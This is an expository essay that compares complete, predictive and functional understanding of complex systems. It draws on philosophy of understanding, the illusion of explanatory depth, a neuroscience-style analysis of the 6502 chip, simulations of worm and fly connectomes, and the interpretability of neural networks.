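# Complete, Predictive and Functional Understanding of Complex Systems

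## What does it mean to understand a complex system?

Understanding a complex system, such as a computer chip, a brain or an artificial neural network, can mean knowing everything about it, being able to predict what it will do, or knowing what it does and how to work with it. Philosophers began studying understanding in its own right towards the end of the twentieth century, after a long period of writing mostly about knowledge. Psychologists have measured how well people judge their own understanding and found that they often judge it poorly. The differences between the three senses matter for the well-known claims that nobody understands the brain, that the mind cannot understand itself, and that no human could understand an advanced AI. Claims like these, that humans cannot understand some system, are called limit claims. People who make them seldom say which sense they mean, and a limit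 claim that is true in one sense can be plainly false in another.

### One heating system, four questions

A home heating system can illustrate the differences between complete, predictive and functional understanding. A boiler heats water, a pump sends the water through a valve to the radiators, and a thermostat on the living-room wall controls the boiler. The thermostat contains a temperature sensor and a switch. With the dial at 20 degrees, the switch turns the boiler on when the sensor's reading falls below 19.5 degrees and off when it rises above 20.5.

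Three people deal with this system. For two winters, one tenant has logged the weather and the minute the boiler started each evening. Her flatmate has never opened the log, but he knows that the heating holds the room at 20 degrees and that the dial changes that temperature. The engineer who installed the system knows every part and how they connect. Suppose we ask each of them the same four questions.

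| Question | Tenant with the log | Flatmate who knows the purpose | Engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When will the heating come on tonight? | About 17:40, give or take ten minutes | When the room gets too cold; no clock time | An estimate, if she has the forecast and works out how fast the room loses heat |
| What if someone opens a window? | No answer, unless the log covers such evenings | The heating comes on sooner and runs longer | The same, and whether the boiler can keep up |
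| What if the sensor sits in the sun? | No answer | A wrong answer: he expects 20 degrees as usual | The sensor is warmer than the room, so the boiler stays off and the room gets cold |
| What if the valve sticks shut? | No answer | The room will be cold, perhaps; he cannot say what the boiler will do | The boiler fires, cuts out when it overheats and fires again, while the radiators stay cold |

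The engineer may not do best in the first row, because the starting time depends on the weather, cooking and how many people are at home, none of which is part of the heating. Two winters of records reflect the combined effect of these factors, so nobody has to work it out. The flatmate is wrong about the sun because he knows only what the system does when it works, and sunlight on the sensor breaks the link between the sensor's temperature and the room's. He would get this right if he also knew that the thermostat responds only to its own temperature.

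The tenant with the log has predictive understanding because she can reliably say what the system will do, whether or not she can say why. Philosophers dispute whether prediction without explanation counts as understanding at all. The flatmate has functional understanding, which means knowing what the system does, what it is for and how to use or change it, without knowing all the details of how it works. It always involves choosing how much detail to leave out. Complete understanding means grasping everything about the system, at every level and without simplification, and in its strict form one person grasps all of it. A claim about understanding can be read in any of these three senses. For example, "Nobody understands this boiler" is false in the functional sense if the flatmate can use it to keep warm.

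The engineer comes nearest to complete understanding, which would require her to know every fact about the system, simplify nothing, and hold all the knowledge she relies on in her own head. She meets none of these demands in full. She has never seen the limescale inside the pipes. She treats the room as having a single temperature, although the air by the window is colder than the air by the radiator. And she trusts the supplier's data sheet for the software on the boiler's control board.

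The three demands fail for different reasons. No one can meet the demand to know every fact about a physical thing. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, observes that only Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the state of the whole universe, could completely understand a phenomenon, because that would require knowing all the variables and conditions in a causal system. By that standard, nobody has understood even a simple device such as a doorbell. Avoiding simplification is hardly easier, and anyone who managed it would lose the short, usable account that made the heating easy to explain.

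The demand that one person understand the whole system is different, because science succeeds without meeting it. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes laypeople's explanations of how things work as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists may not be so different. He argues that science still works because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. So a claimed limit on understanding that depends on this demand may hold for every individual and still leave open what a research community can do.

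### Knowing and understanding

A person can know many facts about a system but understand little of it, because understanding concerns how those facts are connected. Höhl writes in *Scientific Understanding* that she knows she has blond hair by looking at it, but that understanding why she has it also involves genetics, inheritance and her parents' hair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes the objects of understanding, in the most general terms, as connections or relations, such as the dependence of an effect on its cause.

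According to *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, virtually all philosophers agree that someone can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for example by learning it by rote. They disagree about what the rote learner lacks. The most prominent answer, which owes much to the philosopher James Woodward, is the ability to answer what-if questions about how the system would behave if some part or condition were different. Three of the four questions about the heating are of this kind. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others, while someone who has memorised the manual for a single engine may be lost as soon as something is out of place.

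Stephen Grimm, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks that someone who can answer such questions has a causal map in mind, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow for each dependence. In the heating example, arrows run from the window to the room temperature, then to the sensor, the switch, the boiler and, by way of the radiators, back to the room temperature. Grimm emphasizes that the map is "mobile", meaning that whoever grasps it can change the value at one node and follow the consequences along the arrows. In the sunlight question, a new arrow runs directly from the sunlight to the sensor, and a person with the map can work out that the boiler will stay off.

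Alison Hills uses a moral example to make a similar point about what she calls "cognitive control". Someone may accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe assistance to the very needy, but only vaguely grasp how the two claims are related. To understand, she must be able to use the relation, for example to draw further inferences from it.

Kareem Khalifa thinks that none of this requires a special mental power. On his view, understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation, and the abilities involved are the ordinary ones scientists use to test explanations and discard bad ones. He would say that the rote learner has some understanding and would have more if she knew further details or better explanations.

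Bradford Skow's example of litmus paper challenges the idea that knowing why something happened is enough to understand why it happened. A person can know that the paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid, yet not understand why it turned red, because she has no idea how acid does that. Grimm replies that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook understands why her eyes are watering (she is chopping onions) even if she knows nothing of the mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions that produce the tears. This reply seems right, though limited, and suggests that the cook and the chemist each understand the answer to a different question.

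For chips, brains and neural networks, the disagreement between these camps matters less than it might, because the ability to answer what-if questions is the best evidence of understanding available to an outside observer. This is true whether understanding consists in that ability, as Grimm and Hills hold, or the ability is only a sign that someone knows a good explanation. The questions have to be new, because the tenant with the log could memorise the sentence "if the window is open, the heating runs longer" and pass a test that contained only that question.

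### How much is enough

Understanding comes in degrees, though we ordinarily speak of it as something a person has or lacks. Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, begins his account with the greatest possible understanding of a phenomenon. He first suggests that anyone who knows everything there is to know about the phenomenon has it, but then finds that such knowledge is not quite sufficient.

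Kelp imagines someone who learns every fact about a piece of litmus paper changing colour, each from a different informant in a different language, and who has not yet translated them into a single language. This person understands little or nothing, because none of her beliefs rests on any other. For Kelp, maximal understanding of a phenomenon is therefore knowledge that is fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected. Knowledge is well-connected when a person's beliefs support one another in the way that she knows the facts to support and explain one another. How well anyone understands the phenomenon depends on how close she comes to maximal understanding.

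He argues against both of the older camps. He challenges the view that understanding is an ability by describing an omniscient being that is entirely passive and cannot draw inferences or make predictions. It already knows the result of every inference, so it seems odd to deny that it understands. He challenges Khalifa's proposal that knowing a good explanation is the ideal by describing a student who learns the correct explanation of why falling bodies accelerate as they do. She then hears a plausible rival, Aristotle's, on which acceleration depends on mass, and finally learns Galileo's thought experiment about a heavy and a light body tied together. If heavier bodies fell faster, the light body would slow the heavy one, yet the pair should fall faster than either alone because it is heavier. This contradiction shows that the rival is impossible. The student's explanation has not changed,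 but she understands the matter better.

The passive being is far from any actual case, and it does not count against using what-if questions as a practical test for people. The student's case is a stronger objection because it resembles ordinary research, where much of what scientists learn about a system is which explanations of it are wrong.

Hardly anyone comes close to maximum understanding of anything, so Kelp also has to explain when a plain "she understands it" is true. He proposes that the context sets a task, and that the sentence is true if she knows enough to be likely to succeed at the task, assuming she has the other skills it requires. With the same knowledge, she may count as understanding the geography of Scotland when primary-school teachers are discussing an exam, but not when a committee is hiring a professor of geography.

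Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, puts the same idea into formal logic. Uₙφ means that a person meets the nth standard for understanding why φ is the case. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, and some higher finite level m is that of a typical scientist. Anyone who meets a higher standard also meets all the lower ones. Ideal understanding is the infinite conjunction of U₁φ, U₂φ, U₃φ and so on. It is therefore a limit, and a person can keep meeting higher standards forever without reaching it. So we learn very little about the brain from the fact that scientists lack ideal understanding of it.

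Kelp admits that he has no precise measure of distance from the maximum, and there probably isn't a single one. The tenant with the log and her flatmate each know something about the heating that the other does not, and neither is obviously closer to knowing everything. We can rank them only question by question. A claim about understanding therefore needs to specify who understands which system, for which questions, how accurately, and with what time and tools. For example, the tenant with her log can tell at a glance, to within ten minutes, when the heating will start on an ordinary winter evening. The engineer can answer questions about faults, but she may need an afternoon and a pressure gauge.

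Filling in the blanks often settles what looked like a deep disagreement. Höhl quotes Richard Feynman's remark that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". Yet physicists use quantum mechanics to calculate the results of experiments with great accuracy, and engineers use it to design lasers and transistors. If Feynman's remark is true, it applies to a different set of questions, about what the theory implies the world is like.

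### The feeling of understanding

Understanding often comes with a feeling of having grasped something. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted the notion of understanding because bad explanations, such as conspiracy theories, can produce this feeling as well as good ones. Henk de Regt answered that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, a response that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with helping to revive the subject.

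The best-known evidence of how far they diverge comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who in 2002 described what they named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, sets out their procedure:

- Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
- They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
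- They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, with a causal chain linking the steps.
- They answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and then read an expert's explanation.
- They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People thought they knew how a zipper works until they had to write it down, and they then rated their understanding lower than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This difference matters more than the drop itself, since general overconfidence would have affected all of these similarly.

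Later work has found the illusion in novices, experts and children. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) studied 48 children in each of three grades, from kindergarten to fourth grade. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that trying to explain one thing also exposes the illusion about unrelated things. Perhaps people learn from one failure how shallow their explanations are in general, though they may also simply use the rating scale more strictly.

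Other researchers had reported that people hold less extreme political positions after they try to explain a policy in detail, but that result has not replicated consistently, according to Humiston's *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*. This inconsistency doesn't affect the separate finding that people lower their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain something.

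*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people misjudge their understanding of mechanisms in particular because they mistake functional understanding for mechanistic understanding, and that English makes this mistake easier. Someone who is trying to pair a phone with a speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. A person who can answer the question about the button may then believe that she could answer the one about the radio. If this is right, the participants in 2002 did have functional understanding, such as knowing how to use a can opener, but rated it as though it were mechanistic understanding.

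Scientists are probably subject to the same illusion. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that it may affect scientific thinking, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests, as a forecast, that easy access to search engines and AI systems will make it worse, because people tend to count whatever they can quickly look up as their own knowledge. An expert's statement that she understands a system, or that nobody does, is weak evidence until someone has asked her what-if questions.

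### Neural networks and short descriptions

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, into another, such as a score for each digit that the picture might show. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ therefore has the output f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Engineers choose the number of layers and units, but the weights are set by training, a procedure that repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A small network for handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, one layer of 100 units and 10 outputs, has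 79,510 weights and constants. Large language models have many billions. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and repeat the calculation exactly, but no engineer decided what any given weight was for.

The length of a description is the number of symbols in it, and compression means restating the description in fewer symbols. Suppose the tenant's log held one entry for every minute of a 30-day month, a 1 if the boiler was on and a 0 if it was off. The log would contain 43,200 binary digits, or bits. If the boiler starts or stops 20 times a day, she could write down only the 600 moments at which it changed, at 16 bits each, plus one bit for its state at the beginning. This description has 9,601 bits, less than a quarter of the original, and the compression is lossless because she can recover the original log exactly. "On for about eight hours a day" is far shorter, but it is lossy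 because it fits many different logs, so nobody could reconstruct hers from it.

Some philosophers and computer scientists think understanding is close to compression. On this view, a person who understands a subject has something short from which she can recover the facts as she needs them, rather than a long list of separate facts. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* traces the idea to an older view that we understand the world better when we have to accept fewer brute facts. It also records the objection that compression deals with data we already have and may not help with an uncertain future. Daniel Wilkenfeld tries to meet this objection by judging a compression partly by how useful it is.

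How useful the short version is depends on what it leaves out. Wei discusses a forest fire that might have been caused by lightning, arson, an unattended campfire or a faulty power line. Saying "it was one of these four" covers every case but leaves out which one caused this fire.

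## Does a complete description of a system give understanding of it?

Many neuroscientists believe that they don't understand the brain mainly because they lack data. If they had a full record of its parts, connections and activity, they think, good enough software could show how it works. Testing this belief requires a system that has already been completely described, such as a computer chip or an artificial neural network. Biologists also have wiring diagrams for the nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly, but these leave out more than one might expect.

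### A chip with every transistor on file

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console. The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. (A transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls the current between the other two.) The group's simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which amounts to about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and is accurate enough to run old video games.

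Neuroscientists usually record an animal's brain activity while it does something, so Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each one starting up and ran the standard analyses on the data. Engineers know how the chip works, so the two could check each result against that knowledge, which nobody can yet do for a brain.

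The right answer, in outline, is that the processor repeats a short cycle. It reads an instruction from memory, and a circuit called the decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add, these signals send two numbers to the arithmetic unit, and the result goes to a register (a small store for eight binary digits) or back to memory. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-digit adders. Each one-digit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

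The first analysis used only the wiring. An algorithm built to sort neurons into types by their connections divided the transistors around three of the registers into groups. The groups matched differences in what the transistors do: one group stores digits, two others mostly invert signals, and another controls the flow of data between the registers and a shared data line. This is a real discovery, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nothing in the grouping indicates that the chip runs a cycle of instructions.

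For the next analysis, Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a "spike", the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals. They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, a graph that neuroscientists call a tuning curve. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, which in a brain would make them candidates for computing brightness. But none of the five they show is directly related to brightness. The tuning probably arose because the transistors' activity and the picture both changed between stages of the game.

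Correlations were no more helpful. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet the group was far more coordinated than independent parts would be. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons and often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions. Average activity within regions of the chip showed rhythms much like brain waves, although the frequencies are by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another, got some influences right and others wrong. It detected the registers' effect on the accumulator, where the chip collects the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

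Dimensionality reduction came closest to finding something an engineer would recognise. It replaces thousands of activity traces with a few combined traces that reproduce as much of the original data as possible. Jonas and Kording reduced the 3,510 traces to six and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. Two of the six followed the clock that synchronises the chip's operations, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording recognised these signals because they already had the list of 25, and knowing that the chip has a clock does little to explain how it adds two numbers.

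### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists also learn what a brain region does by seeing what an animal can no longer do when the region is damaged. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. All three games still worked for 1,565 transistors, all three failed for 1,560, and exactly one failed for 186. By the usual reasoning about brain damage, a transistor is a "Donkey Kong transistor" if forcing it on makes only Donkey Kong fail.

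This label can misrepresent what a transistor does. Suppose a transistor helps the adder carry a one from one binary digit to the next, and that only some sums come out wrong when it is stuck. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that performs one of those sums before drawing its first frame, then only Donkey Kong fails, even though the transistor does the same job in any program that uses the adder.

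The experiment shows that Donkey Kong won't start when this transistor is stuck, but it is a mistake to infer the transistor's function from that. The mistake becomes clear when someone tries to predict how other programs would behave. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" suggests that any other game would run without it. An engineer who knows that it is part of the adder would predict that any program that performs one of the affected sums will go wrong, including programs nobody has written yet.

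The engineer can name each module on the chip, point to the area of silicon it covers and say how its outputs depend on its inputs. She probably also knows several other circuits that would do the same job, so she can say that the games would still run with an adder of a different design. The analyses didn't reveal that the chip had an adder. The wiring list includes every transistor in the adder but has no entry for "adder". To find it, someone has to notice that certain transistors together perform addition, which requires knowing how binary addition works.

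### Objections to the chip study

One objection is that brains differ from chips. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors, and other parts of a brain can sometimes take over from a damaged one. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that the chip should still be easier to understand, because it has one type of part, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment on any component.

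This reply is good but incomplete, because some differences between brains and chips could make the same methods work better on brains. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) notes that most of the fruit fly's descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, each set off one stereotyped behaviour when activated. For example, a spike in the giant fiber triggers an escape take-off. "Escape neuron" is a much better description of the giant fiber than "Donkey Kong transistor" is of any transistor on the chip. So the chip study shows that an experiment on a single part isn't enough to justify such a label, but the label may still be right.

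Other objections are that better experiments exist and that the analyses were naive. Jonas and Kording largely agree. Starting a game uses much of the chip at once, and they say the results would have meant more if they had made the processor repeat a single operation. They call their own use of the methods naive and point out that their form of dimensionality reduction assumes linear relationships, which transistors don't have. Given these limitations, the study doesn't show that neuroscientists could never understand a chip. However, every remedy they propose is a better experiment, theory or method of analysis. More measurements of the same kind would not have helped, because they already had all of them.

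The study also doesn't show that complete wiring diagrams are useless. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), a review of research on wiring diagrams, argues that nobody could reverse-engineer a microprocessor without one. Jonas and Kording say much the same, since their simulator depended on the diagram.

### The worm with 302 neurons

*C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986, after a decade of tracing cells by hand on printed electron-microscope images, biologists published its connectome, a diagram showing which neurons meet at synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes signals to another. The diagram still had a gap in the worm's nerve cord. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that earlier researchers had filled this gap by assuming, without justification, that some of the neurons they had reconstructed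 were representative of others.

If the wiring diagram explained how the nervous system works, we should be able to use it to predict which neurons respond when one becomes active. Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), using 113 worms with genes that made their neurons both respond to light and glow when active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict statistical criterion, 1,310 of these pairs showed a reliable response.

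They then simulated the same experiment, using the wiring diagram for the connections and gene expression to estimate whether each one excites or inhibits. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured responses, but the overall fit was very poor. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was below 0, meaning the simulation did worse than assigning the average response to every pair. Many directly connected pairs showed no response, and some pairs with almost no predicted response had a large one.

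One possible explanation is that the diagram shows the right connections but the researchers guessed their strengths wrong. To check this, Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor. They also repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and can reach neurons that share no synapse with the neuron that released them. The wiring diagram predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better, as expected if the diagram leaves out signals that normal worms send through neuropeptides.

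The neuron RID is a clear example. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants the responses were weak or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only by such routes. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of this "wireless" network, based on which neurons produce each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it.

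One reason for caution is that the worms lay still under the microscope, and the added genes made them move much more slowly than ordinary worms even when free. Some of the disagreement may also come from the simulation's assumptions about timing. But RID's effect on neurons it barely connects to doesn't depend on any simulation.

The worm is a weaker test than the chip of whether a complete description gives understanding, because the worm's description was never complete. The wiring diagram lists the synapses but omits the neuropeptides, the strength of each connection and the changes that come with experience. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that, forty years after the diagram was published, an impressive whole-organism simulation of the worm still includes only 136 of the 302 neurons.

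### The fruit fly's brain

In 2024 researchers published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Earlier models of the whole brain covered about 15 per cent of the neurons and estimated many connections from how close the cells were to each other. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), these earlier models had limited ability to predict what particular neurons do.

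Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the new diagram into a simulation in which every neuron obeys the same simple equation:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. With no input, v drifts back to V₀. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. Each spike raises g in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the sending neuron is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory. This amount is the model's only free parameter. The other values come from the diagram, from software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter, and from earlier studies.

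When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's feeding tube fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100. They then compared the model with living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube and 95 would not. Ten of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the 95.

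Of the 164 predictions that they could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because most of the 106 types have no effect on the feeding tube, and someone who answered "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them. Without this set of tests, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent, which is still high for a model with one free parameter. Researchers had also thought that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding. Experiments confirmed this, and also confirmed the model's prediction that a strong sugar solution would overcome the effect.

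The tests in the fly were very different from those in the worm, which may be why the results seem to conflict. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron takes part in a few well-studied pathways for feeding and grooming, while Randi and colleagues asked how strongly each neuron affects every other one. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly where signals travel outside synapses. This may be why it fails for a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. Another error arises because the model's neurons are silent until stimulated. In real flies, the cell type Phantom triggers feeding, probably by inhibiting a neuron that holds feeding back. In the model that neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing.

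Larger diagrams have followed. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, from 2025, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. Checking its 166,691 neurons took an estimated 44 person-years. The diagram is only approximately complete, because the software missed about a fifth of the synaptic connections and about a fifth of those it reported were wrong. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a model of the male nerve cord which predicted that DNb08, a descending neuron nobody had tested, would produce rhythmic leg movement. When experimenters activated DNb08 in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically.

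The most ambitious test so far is the October 2026 preprint by Minnick and colleagues. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), among others, uses the fly's wiring as the layout of a controller for a simulated body, but Minnick and colleagues did no training. They applied the parameters of the 2024 model, unchanged, to 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of a female fly. Using criteria written down in advance, they checked 15 pathways whose role is known from experiments, and seven passed.

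They also placed the network in a simulated body. One fixed rule translated smells and looming objects into sensory activity, and another translated motor activity into steps. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in arenas with obstacles. It reached 18 per cent with a rewired network, in which each neuron had different partners but kept the number and signs of its connections. So the particular wiring matters, although the rules for walking came from the researchers and not from the fly.

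The simulation's failures are informative too. In a living fly, the giant fiber drives a jump muscle's motor neuron partly through an electrical connection that the diagram does not include. The simulated signal did not get through until Minnick and colleagues added this connection by hand, which they knew to do from earlier experiments on flies. Simulated smells activated 68 per cent of the cells in a region important for learning, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in real flies, until the researchers reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value.

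Even where the simulation worked, running it didn't explain how it worked. To find out which part of the network the fly needed for navigation, Minnick and colleagues had to damage the simulated brain and observe what the fly could no longer do, much as they would have done with an animal. They could repeat the experiment as often as they liked without harming any flies, but they still had to think of it and interpret the result.

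### Every weight on file

As with the chip, we have a complete description of an artificial neural network, since its file of weights, unlike the worm's wiring diagram, leaves nothing out. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand this code. After training, the network has millions of weights. Even with this complete description, Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog.

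A person with the file and a fast enough computer has predictive understanding of the network, since she can reliably find out what it will do. She can change any weight, run the network again and read off the result. But the computer does the calculation, and she may be no better at guessing the next result than she was at the beginning. Jonas and Kording were in the same position with their chip. Their experiment with stuck transistors gave them correct answers to 10,530 what-if questions, one for each transistor in each game, but they could not tell from these answers that the chip had an adder or what would happen in a fourth game. The engineer can say a good deal about a fourth game before anyone runs it.

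Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding a system requires a compact account of it, and they doubt that one exists for networks that do complicated things. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go as well as the best programs, and Lillicrap and Kording think that any short set would leave out rules that matter a lot. A network that recognises objects has to store many arbitrary facts about the world, such as that balloons are usually made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No formula will generate facts like these.

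Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, as temperature and pressure describe a gas, so that they can make accurate predictions without tracking every detail. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry effects of the animal's whole life. They recommend studying how brains and neural networks learn, because the rules of learning are short enough to write down.

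Their argument is a plausible case against a short account of everything a network does, but a weaker one against understanding any part of it. Someone who has never seen the code of Donkey Kong can easily understand the adder on the chip, and a network might contain parts like this. The advice to study learning also has a limitation. The training code helps answer questions about training, such as what would happen with different examples, but it doesn't explain why a particular network mistook a particular dog for a cat.

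Since 2019, researchers have put much more work into explaining trained networks from the inside (a later section describes the results). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, copy and manipulate everything inside a language model, which nobody can do with a brain, but it describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing findings and little agreement on a framework. Because no engineer designed a trained network's internal parts, these researchers also have no equivalent of the 25 known signals with which Jonas and Kording could compare patterns of activity. They have to propose what a pattern does and test the proposal by experiment, and the complete file is extremely useful for that.

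## Can a system be predicted without being understood?

The tenant with the log can predict her heating without being able to explain it. Similarly, anyone with a network's weights can predict its outputs without being able to explain them. Such cases are hard to reconcile with the account of scientific explanation that was dominant for several decades in the twentieth century, according to which explaining an event and predicting it are the same reasoning done at different times.

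### Hempel's symmetry thesis

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the facts of the case. Suppose a water pipe burst last night. We can deduce that it would burst because it was full and sealed, the temperature fell to −10 °C, water expands when it freezes, and iron pipes can stretch only slightly. Someone who knew all this yesterday evening could have used the same argument to predict the burst. On this view, the only difference between an explanation and a prediction is whether we already know that the event happened. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, notes that Hempel also connected understanding to prediction, because he thought an explanation helps us understand an event by showing that we should have expected it.

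According to the thesis, every good explanation could have served as a prediction, and every good prediction could serve as an explanation. The barometer is the standard counterexample to the second claim. A storm usually follows a sharp fall in the barometer's reading, so we can predict the storm from the reading. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

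The flagpole example illustrates a similar point with an exact law. A pole of height h casts a shadow of length L = h / tan θ, where θ is the angle of the sun above the horizon. With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 17.3 metres, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. We can also calculate the height from the shadow, since h = L tan θ. This calculation is just as valid, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. Hempel's account doesn't distinguish between the two calculations, because both deduce a true conclusion from a true law.

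By 1965 Hempel firmly defended only the first half of the thesis, and even that half has a well-known counterexample, from the philosopher Michael Scriven. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, so syphilis seems to explain why a patient has it. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so nobody could have predicted it. Hempel replied that syphilis is only part of the explanation. We may also know the laws of a chaotic system exactly and still be unable to predict its behavior far ahead. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that for complex systems we can often predict only general patterns. Later sections discuss both points.

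### Watching the needle and pushing it

Someone who has recorded her barometer's readings and the weather for ten years can predict the weather under the same conditions, such as next week's storms at her house. If she takes the barometer to a cabin in the mountains, the conditions are new, and the pattern in her records no longer holds because air pressure is lower at altitude even in fine weather. She also can't use her records to predict the effect of an intervention, such as opening the case and pushing the needle down.

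Some made-up numbers show how far apart these predictions can be. Say the air pressure is low on one day in five, and a storm follows on 60 per cent of those days and 5 per cent of the others. If the barometer is accurate, then

P(storm | reading is low) = 0.60.

If someone pushes the needle down on a day chosen at random, the chance of a storm is the same as on any other day:

P(storm | do(reading is low)) = 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16.

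The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable rather than observing it. To get the second number right, the owner has to know that the pressure moves the needle, not the reverse. The bad explanation of the storm got this wrong. Similarly, making the flagpole taller lengthens its shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole.

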